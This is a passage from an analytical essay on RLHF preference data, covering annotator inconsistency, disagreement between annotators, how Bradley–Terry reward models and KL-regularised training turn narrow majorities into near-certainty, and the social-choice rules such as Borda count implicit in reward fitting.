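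The method of asking can even reverse a preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people a bet with a high chance of a modest win and another with a low chance of a large win. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. These people would give a developer opposite labels depending on whether they were asked to choose or to set prices.

Measurement non-invariance means that different people understand the same question differently, so their answers don't measure the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jefferson that questions whether the standard liberal–conservative scale is valid for Black Americans. If some people understand "conservative" differently from the survey's designers, an average over everyone mixes answers to different questions. The same happens when annotators understand "helpful" differently. Each annotator may give the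 same answer every time, so repeating the question would not reveal the problem.

### Similar items, different scores

Detecting non-attitudes and constructed preferences requires the same person to judge the same thing more than once, but preference datasets rarely include repeated judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues found enough of them to study in two datasets. In PRISM, participants scored chatbot responses to their own prompts. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated prompts for harm from 0 to 100.

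The researchers used an embedding model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning. In PRISM, they kept pairs of prompts that the same annotator had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 out of 1. They lowered the threshold to 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated an identical prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the annotator's scores for the two prompts differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores.

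By this definition, 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms, so Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the problem isn't confined to a few unreliable people.

Both percentages include cases where the annotator may have had good reason to give different scores. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs count as candidates. A robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, with the same similarity threshold, gave 54.9%, and the paper does not explain why this differs from the 19.9%.

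The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that one prompt was more harmful than the other in each of the remaining four. In more than 100 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. Annotators' two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and in 24.2% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored one of these requests 100 and the other 0.

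Two requests about a reactor, one about ignoring alarms and the other about maximising power output, received average scores 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such gaps to surface wording, but people may instead have seen a difference in substance. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

### One greeting, three scores

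A stricter test used only cases in which one PRISM annotator had scored the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases with a gap of at least 15 points, and the average gap was 35. In one case, a chatbot answered "Hello" by saying hi and offering to help, and the same person scored this reply 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers sorted the cases by hand, considering the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference.

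| Category | Cases | Average gap | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
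| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | Agreement with a user's view of people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The Kanye West example shows how a constructed preference might work. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator's score may have depended on which description came to mind.

All 25 non-attitudes involved pleasantries or factual questions, and only four of the 44 cases involved value-laden content. This gives little support to the paper's claim that these failures are common for the value judgements that matter most. The classification also made it almost inevitable that non-attitudes would rarely involve value-laden content, because the researchers used the label mainly for content on which they couldn't imagine a stable preference, and people plainly can have preferences about political or moral content.

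We also can't tell from these cases how often annotators contradict themselves, because the researchers selected the cases for their large gaps. Smaller gaps are expected, since participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the number. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recommend treating two scores as a tie if they are within a threshold of 5 to 10 points, a range based partly on how participants scored duplicate responses.

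In some of the 44 cases, the annotator may have scored both copies of a response at the same time rather than on separate occasions. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two responses from the same model side by side, and these could be identical. In one case, a reply to a user's thanks for investment advice was scored 100 and 50, and that reply is unlikely to have recurred word for word in a separate conversation. If both copies were on the screen together, the annotator may have used the sliders just to choose one of them. The scores would still be a poor measure of quality, but they would not be evidence that the annotator's opinion had changed.

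### Noise or a viewpoint

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistency affects verdicts about harm. They had language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme with at least five rated prompts, they then calculated

inconsistency = (variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme) / (average variance of equally large random sets of that annotator's ratings).

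A value near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Annotators in the less consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than those in the more consistent half, and inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with the average rating. Filtering out the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

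The paper doesn't explain how it got 18.6% from the counts in its simulation. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

A larger problem is that the measure compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same one. Suppose two annotators rate five privacy prompts:

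- Annotator X gives 90, 90, 90, 80 and 80. The average is 86 and the variance is 24.
- Annotator Y gives 90, 80, 50, 20 and 10. The average is 50 and the variance is 1,000.

If random sets of each person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, X's inconsistency is 0.024 and Y's is 1. Y may have been guessing, or may have thought carefully about each prompt and found some requests much worse than others. Filtering out Y raises the average rating from 68 to 86. If Y was guessing, filtering removes noise, but if Y would give the same five ratings next week, it removes a view of harm that is more lenient and distinguishes more between requests.

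The link between inconsistency and leniency fits both explanations. People who guess on a scale from 0 to 100 will average about 50, so they will look lenient if other people rate most prompts above 50. People who distinguish mild cases from severe ones will also average lower than people who rate everything in a theme as severe.

Annotators' race, gender, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent they were. Filtering out inconsistent annotators would therefore probably not exclude one demographic group, but it could still exclude a viewpoint, since people who share a trait often disagree about harm. Repeating the same prompts would distinguish between the two explanations. Until someone does this, there is no clear reason to think the filtered verdicts are more accurate than the unfiltered ones.

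### Inattention and better noise models

A simpler explanation for these inconsistencies is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and type of content, and persist among annotators who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently. This reply is reasonable for the reactor requests, where annotators were much less consistent than on the Goldman Sachs questions. It is less convincing for the greeting, because someone who passed a few attention checks might well have stopped caring about a dull task and scored "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

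Another objection is that developers can handle unstable answers with a richer statistical model, such as a Bradley–Terry model with added parameters for each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is possible, but argue that the four categories need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information about values, whereas a constructed preference contains some as long as the wording stays the same. They add that ordinary noise models work poorly when errors lean in one direction, as they believe the lenient harm ratings do.

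The point about leniency depends on the doubtful measure of inconsistency, and a model could include a parameter for leniency anyway. The argument for different treatment is stronger because it concerns missing data, which no extra parameter can replace. If each annotator judges each item only once, a model has to estimate reliability largely from agreement with other annotators, so it may treat someone with a stable but unusual view as unreliable.

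### Repeating pairwise comparisons

RLHF usually relies on choices between responses, and a choice can be stable even when ratings are not. An annotator who scores everything 15 points lower on a bad day will still prefer the same response. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) offers some evidence that choices are more reliable. Five annotators judged the same 612 pairs of images by choosing between them and by rating each image separately. They agreed more when they chose directly (a kappa of 0.373) than when the researchers inferred their choices from the ratings (0.306). But the study measured agreement between people about images, so it is only weak evidence about whether one person would choose the same text twice.

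*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether annotators would give the same answer twice. Participants compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. The researchers nevertheless used only the "much better" judgements to train and test their reward model.

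A repeat rate of 68% can mean very different things. Leaving ties aside, suppose that a share s of the answers are guesses, which match half the time, and that the rest never change. Then

(1 − s) + s/2 = 0.68, so s = 0.64.

On this account, which resembles Converse's, nearly two-thirds of the labels are non-attitudes. Suppose instead that everyone leans towards one response and picks it with probability p on each occasion. Then

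p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, so p = 0.8.

In this case, every label reflects a real but imperfectly stable preference, which the Bradley–Terry formula can represent well. Asking people twice cannot show which account is correct. Either way, some apparent disagreement between annotators may come from people who would answer differently if asked again. The 68% is even slightly below the 72.6% agreement between different annotators at OpenAI, although the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

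Some judgements are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference because it is a more descriptive question.

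Wu tested whether people notice when someone else changes their answer. Fifty participants compared pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, Wu presented the rejected response on the next page as the one they had selected and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

Wu concludes that context shapes preferences in ways that people cannot detect. But people can have a preference and still fail to object when the response they chose is swapped for another. In 34.5% of cases, participants justified their choice with details from the response they had originally picked, so they had some memory of it. Only 21% of the justifications drew on the substituted response, and another 35.5% were too vague to trace to either. In ordinary labelling, nobody swaps the responses, and the interface saves the original choice.

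### Context and delivery

Stronger evidence that context affects choices comes from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. To save money, the site sometimes answered a repeated prompt with a stored response, which appeared almost at once. Otherwise it generated a new response, which appeared gradually. A random draw decided which kind of response a visitor got.

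Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found 265 stored texts that had received votes both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared all at once. Excluding ties, the same text won 57% of its votes in the gradual form and 29% in the instant form. Visitors also called the instant version less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect, although the words were identical.

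The result shows that something absent from both the text and the label can decide a vote, and that people may then give reasons that refer to the text. It doesn't show anyone changing their mind, because different visitors saw the two versions. Many of the repeated prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, where two correct answers differ little. But the effect was larger for long answers. Appearing at once reduced a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points when the answers were short and by 48 when they were longer than 1,500 characters.

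Position mattered greatly in the stockings experiment, but *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no tendency to choose the first or second response. It also found that annotators who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, a pattern the researchers interpret as indecision. Developers could perhaps use such behaviour to identify unsettled answers without asking annotators the same question twice.

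### Consequences for a reward model

Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether unstable answers harm a trained model, and they describe the benefits of filtering as an open question. Wu partly answered it by reversing a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF and training two small reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on unaltered test pairs by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed, and for the larger one, when about 33% were.

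A guess matches the annotator's usual choice half the time, so about 33% or 65% of the labels would have to be guesses to reverse that many. A smaller gap is also partly appropriate, since the Bradley–Terry formula should give less confident predictions when labels are less reliable. Reward models therefore seem fairly robust to random guesses. They were much less robust when Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the signal. Annotators are probably least settled on such close pairs, but they would be more likely to split their answers than to reverse all of them. A shared influence, such as how fast a response appears, is a greater danger because it can push many answers in the same direction.

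Developers could measure some of this cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project, at $0.50 per judgement. Rewording some items would also test for framing effects. Neither check would identify annotators who always interpret "helpful" in their own way, so the researchers recommend interviewing some annotators about how they understand the criteria.

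## What a single reward score does when annotators disagree

Even when every annotator has a settled preference and reports it accurately, annotators can want different things, and a reward model gives each response only one score. The Bradley–Terry formula produces that score without anyone deciding how to combine conflicting labels. The result depends on how the annotators split, which other responses are in the data, and how strongly the developers train the language model towards higher scores.

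### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Most public preference datasets don't show when annotators disagreed, because they contain either one annotator's label for each pair or a label that combines several. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the individual judgements behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether the better response was significantly or only slightly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The paper treated a one-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

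Preferences count as diverging here if annotators favoured opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This happened on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between annotators was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

The 39% can overstate how divided annotators are, because it counts a pair as a disagreement even if only one of the four annotators dissents. If each annotator independently had a 10% chance of choosing the less popular response, four annotators would disagree on 34% of pairs. Annotators conflicted more sharply, with each response significantly preferred by at least one of them, on 74 of 500 test pairs in MultiPref (15%) and 69 of 576 in HelpSteer2 (12%).

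To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
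| Format | Lists or headings in a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other plays the part | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | Different algorithms named for the same mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | How much physics to include when explaining Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
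| Two kinds of refusal | Different ways of rejecting a prompt's claim about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to suggest ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. The figures for length, format and unclear prompts add up to 78% in MultiPref and 98% in HelpSteer2, while the four causes involving safety and refusals add up to 45% and 8%. The 45% is partly due to the choice of prompts, since some of MultiPref's prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Most disagreements in general-purpose data therefore seem to be about how to answer ordinary questions rather than whether to answer dangerous ones.

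Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual predilections cause most disagreements and errors cause relatively few, but their evidence supports this only roughly. With a sample of 50, a figure of 38% could easily correspond to 25% or 50% of the whole dataset. The three coders often disagreed about the causes themselves, with a kappa of just under 0.6. They also worked from the texts without asking the annotators for their reasons. A coder can see from the texts that one response is seven times as long as the other, but not how much an annotator values caution. An annotator may also prefer the longer response because it includes a warning that the shorter one omits, so even a preference about length is not always a matter of taste.

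### How reward models treat contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset in two ways, using either a single majority label for each pair or every annotator's label as a separate training example. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it favoured, on pairs held out from training. A model that had learned where people disagree would give probabilities closer to 0.5 when preferences diverged.

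| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Preferences diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Preferences diverged sharply | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were split as when they agreed. This is unsurprising for models trained on majority labels, because a three-to-one vote and a four-to-nil vote produce the same label. Training on all the labels made the models less confident about nearly every pair, but did not teach them which pairs divide people. It should have helped, because the loss for a three-to-one split is lowest when the model gives the majority's choice a probability of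 0.75.

A single score per response can represent a near-even split among annotators by a small gap between two scores, so the Bradley–Terry formula is only part of the problem. These reward models also failed to learn when the gap should be small. The responses do contain some information about when annotators will disagree, since models that predict a spread of scores did better on the same data.

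Developers therefore can't find contested pairs by looking for small gaps between reward scores. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, all four of their Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than chance, and two much larger public reward models did no better. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, would not have revealed the problem. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels predicted individual annotators' choices with 66.3% accuracy, and the one trained on all labels with 64.8%. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 68.3% and 67.8%.

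Language models that judge responses in place of annotators also tend to pick a winner when annotators disagree. On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner for 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which annotators agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often for diverging pairs (57.3%) than for pairs on which annotators agreed (64.6%). When annotators were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A team that uses such a judge gets a consistent policy on refusals, possibly without anyone having chosen it.

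*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that a popular public reward model predicted preferences less accurately when a prompt had several good answers. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. Part of the gap arose because prompts with several good answers came more often from datasets the model had not trained on. Within familiar datasets, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69. The estimates were also only three people's guesses about what others would prefer, so the result is modest evidence that reward models do worst where opinion varies most.

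### From a narrow majority to near-certainty

Now suppose the reward model works perfectly. Of the annotators who judged a pair, 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, and the fitted gap between the scores is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

So far, the split has survived. The next stage of RLHF trains the language model to raise the expected score, minus β times a penalty for departing from the starting model π₀. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses and the starting model gives each a probability of one half. If q is the trained model's probability of giving A, training maximises

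q · 0.41 − β[q ln(q / 0.5) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / 0.5)],

leaving out a constant. The slope of this expression is zero when ln(q / (1 − q)) = 0.41 / β. The odds of A over B are therefore 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. With any number of responses, the general solution is

π(response) ∝ π₀(response) · exp(r(response) / β).

If β is 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the model gives A 60% of the time, matching the annotators. If β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model would give the more popular response.

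| β | 51/49 split | 60/40 split | 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Direct preference optimisation has the same solution. If developers instead train on majority labels, the reward gap can grow almost without limit, so the model may give A nearly every time even with a β of 1.

The starting model also affects the result. Suppose it gives B nine times as often as A. A strong penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model, so with a β of 1 it gives A only 14% of the time, although most annotators prefer A. Weakening the penalty to a β of 0.1 raises this to 87%, which exaggerates the majority's preference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case, in which minority preferences virtually disappear,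 preference collapse. They point out that it can occur even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so better labels would not prevent it.

The formula describes training that continues until it reaches the best possible solution. Developers often stop earlier, which leaves more variety, and real prompts have a vast number of possible responses instead of two. But there are signs of the same effect in practice. Slocum and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, then prompted it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model kept reusing the same doctor's name, and both stories they print are about a Dr. Amelia looking after her ailing father. Annotators presumably didn't insist on that name, but a slight advantage in score, or in the starting model, is enough to make one of many acceptable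 names dominate.

Suppose 60% of users prefer one response, 40% prefer another, and the model doesn't know which group a user belongs to. If it always gives the majority's choice, 60% of users get the response they prefer. If it mixes its answers 60/40 to match the split, a randomly chosen user gets their preferred response with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that when three people prefer one response and two prefer another, giving only the majority's choice ignores the other two, and that a 60/40 mixture is more balanced. But for something like the length of an answer, the mixture leaves more people dissatisfied and makes the assistant less predictable.

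Matching the proportions of people who hold each view makes more sense when variety is valuable in itself. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that names the minimum wage 99% of the time would give millions of people the same political answer. Arguably, the model should instead describe all four views in one response, which would make the proportions less important.

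If disagreement is mostly random error, exaggerating the majority preference helps. Slocum and colleagues' method splits the penalty into two parts so that developers can adjust variety separately from closeness to the starting model. The method can reproduce the annotators' proportions exactly, but it performed best at a setting between full proportionality and ordinary training. They suggest that label noise may be one reason, because favouring the majority then removes mistakes, as a vote would. However, the same β applies to every pair, so training that corrects annotators' slips on factual questions also suppresses the minority view on contested ones.

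### The voting rule inside the formula

With two responses, the Bradley–Terry score favours the one that most annotators prefer, but with three or more it may not. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied labels that depend on hidden context, meaning anything that influences the label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that the fitted scores then rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average win rate against the others.

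The proof is short. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set it out by finding the point where changing any one score no longer reduces the loss. At that point, for every response A,

average of σ(r(A) − r(rival)) = average share of annotators who prefer A to the rival.

The formula gives the correct average win rate for each response, but not necessarily the correct win rate against any particular alternative. Because σ is an increasing function, a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

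Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer each row's response to each column's. The last column shows the scores that best fit these shares, with A's score set to zero.

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
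| B | 0.45 | – | 1 | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

Most annotators think A is the best of the three responses, yet B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. From these scores, the reward model would predict that only 37% of annotators prefer A to B, when 55% do. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained language model produces B 99.5% of the time.

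This result can be defended. In the example above, 45% of annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so B is a reasonable compromise. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example, in which three people out of five like blue best but red wins the Borda count, and calls the outcome counterintuitive. But the other two like blue least, and nobody likes red least. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that divide people. Critics object that this favours the bland over the distinctive. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that assistants may seem like "the safe average" partly for this reason, and not only because developers train them to be safe. That is a plausible prediction from the theorem, though other parts of training could produce the same blandness.

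### Majority votes, paraphrases and tactical answers

Xiao, Shi and colleagues show that if developers instead take a majority vote on each pair before training, the scores rank responses by the number of rivals they beat, which is the Copeland rule. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A now gets the highest score. In this example, majority voting, which can look like data cleaning, changes which response the model learns to give.

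Xiao, Shi and colleagues also offer an explanation of why RLHF works well despite the faults of the Borda count. Developers usually pay for only one label per pair, so every recorded comparison is unanimous. If one response beats all the others in such data, it always gets the top score. This theorem is correct, but the "majority" may be a single person, so having one label per pair conceals the disagreement without settling it in the majority's favour. If a different, randomly chosen annotator judges each pair in the example, A beats both rivals only 30% of the time, and B does so 45% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same score.

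The Borda count is also sensitive to which responses are in the dataset. Everyone in the example ranks C directly below B, so C could be a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. If the developers had never sampled C, A would have scored higher than B, by 55% to 45%. Adding the paraphrase reverses their order, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Halpern and colleagues regard this as a natural risk for language models, which tend to produce many versions of the same few answers. The number of versions depends as much on how the developers sampled the responses as on what people prefer.

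One remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others, but somebody has to choose how to measure similarity. If two answers about abortion differ only in using "fetus" or "unborn child", one annotator might see them as near-duplicates and another as opposites.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators could also influence the scores by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who like A best falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls from 0.725 to 0.45, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.55. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, and they rarely know which responses compete with one another. Visitors to a public voting site, or an organised group with a political aim, might have more reason to try.

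These results assume unlimited labels and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. Real reward models use the same parameters to score everything, which lets them judge new responses but creates other faults. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that Bradley–Terry fitting can break basic requirements of a fair voting rule when the reward model adds up weighted features of a response. Even if every annotator prefers one response to another, the fitted model can rank the other higher, because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

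Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using real labels from HH-RLHF. The hidden context was which question each annotator had been asked, since some had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels and another on both together. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to elicit harmful responses from a language model.

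| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model fell between the other two on both measures. The share of these harmful responses that won, a quarter, depended on the mixture of labels and how the formula combined them. Nobody had chosen that share or decided how much helpfulness could make up for harm.

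### Strength of preference

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for them but seriously harms students who need the money.

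Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 units. Including it then raises the average benefit by 3.2 units (−0.8 + 4), but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always identify the response with the highest average benefit, however many labels it has. The scores do rank responses by average benefit if differences between individuals act like random variation that is similar for every response. The differences in the Pell Grant case don't fit that condition, because one group consistently cares far more about one kind of information.

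The same limitation can hide the difference between indifference and conflict. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each annotator makes only one comparison, a population that barely cares which response it gets can produce the same even split as one divided into two camps with strong preferences. Under some assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to tell these populations apart. Developers could also ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response, as in MultiPref, though one person may choose "significantly better" where another with an equally strong preference chooses "slightly better".

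Giving more weight to stronger preferences can favor whoever has the most extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against. A student who can't afford college has a good claim to extra weight, but being furious at any mention of a rival religion doesn't give someone such a claim. Telling these cases apart requires deciding which interests deserve protection, which can't be done from a numerical measure of intensity alone.

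### Choosing a rule is a value judgement

Social choice theory is the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Its best-known result is a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, which *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies to RLHF. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

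- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, which is why the paraphrase could reverse the order of A and B. Majority voting on each pair satisfies that condition but doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator's are consistent. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives the three responses equal scores, which hides the two-to-one majority on each pair.

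*AI Alignment and Social Choice* also discusses a theorem by Amartya Sen about individual rights. A rule that works for any preferences and respects unanimity can't also guarantee even two people the final say over one matter each. The conflict arises because people care about what others do. For example, one person may want a chatbot to refuse violent fiction to everybody, while another thinks adults should decide for themselves what to read.

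These theorems rule out only a method that succeeds for every conceivable set of preferences, and many real pairs cause no trouble because nearly everyone agrees. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) points out that RLHF also differs from the settings that social choice theorists usually study. Halpern and colleagues note that voters choose among a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model must score responses and prompts that no annotator has judged. An election also normally produces one winner, but a language model can give different answers on different occasions.

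Some researchers use that freedom to replace the single score with a maximal lottery, which assigns each response a probability. The probabilities are chosen so that a response drawn from them does at least as well, on average, in a majority vote against a response drawn from any other set of probabilities. In the circular example, each response gets a probability of one third. In the example with 55% and 45%, A gets a probability of 1. Adding an exact copy of B would not change that result, so the lottery avoids one of the Borda count's faults. However, the 45% who rank A last would get it every time.

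Every rule favours some outcomes over others. Borda favours broadly acceptable responses, Copeland favours responses that win majorities, and maximising average benefit favours people with a lot at stake. Other rules favour equality. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 units to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a rule that multiplies people's benefits would choose the first, since 2 × 2 is greater than 3 × 1.

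Choosing among these rules is a value judgement, separate from the annotators' judgements about the responses. Someone could know every annotator's ranking and every theorem and still reject any of the rules without making a factual mistake. Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model make this choice whether or not they think about it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that they should make it deliberately, along with choices about whom to ask and what kind of feedback to collect.

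### The case for a default

A developer might reply that a product needs some default. A chatbot has to answer the question about necklaces at some length, and any length from 53 to 356 words will disappoint somebody, so an average of many people's preferences may be as fair as any other rule. It gives every annotator's label the same weight and the developer's own opinion no extra weight. The Borda count has a good claim to be a fair average because it tends to choose responses that few people strongly dislike.

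This reply is strong for most of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues found. A chatbot rarely wrongs people by using headings they would have left out, and training a separate model for every formatting preference would cost a company a lot for little benefit.

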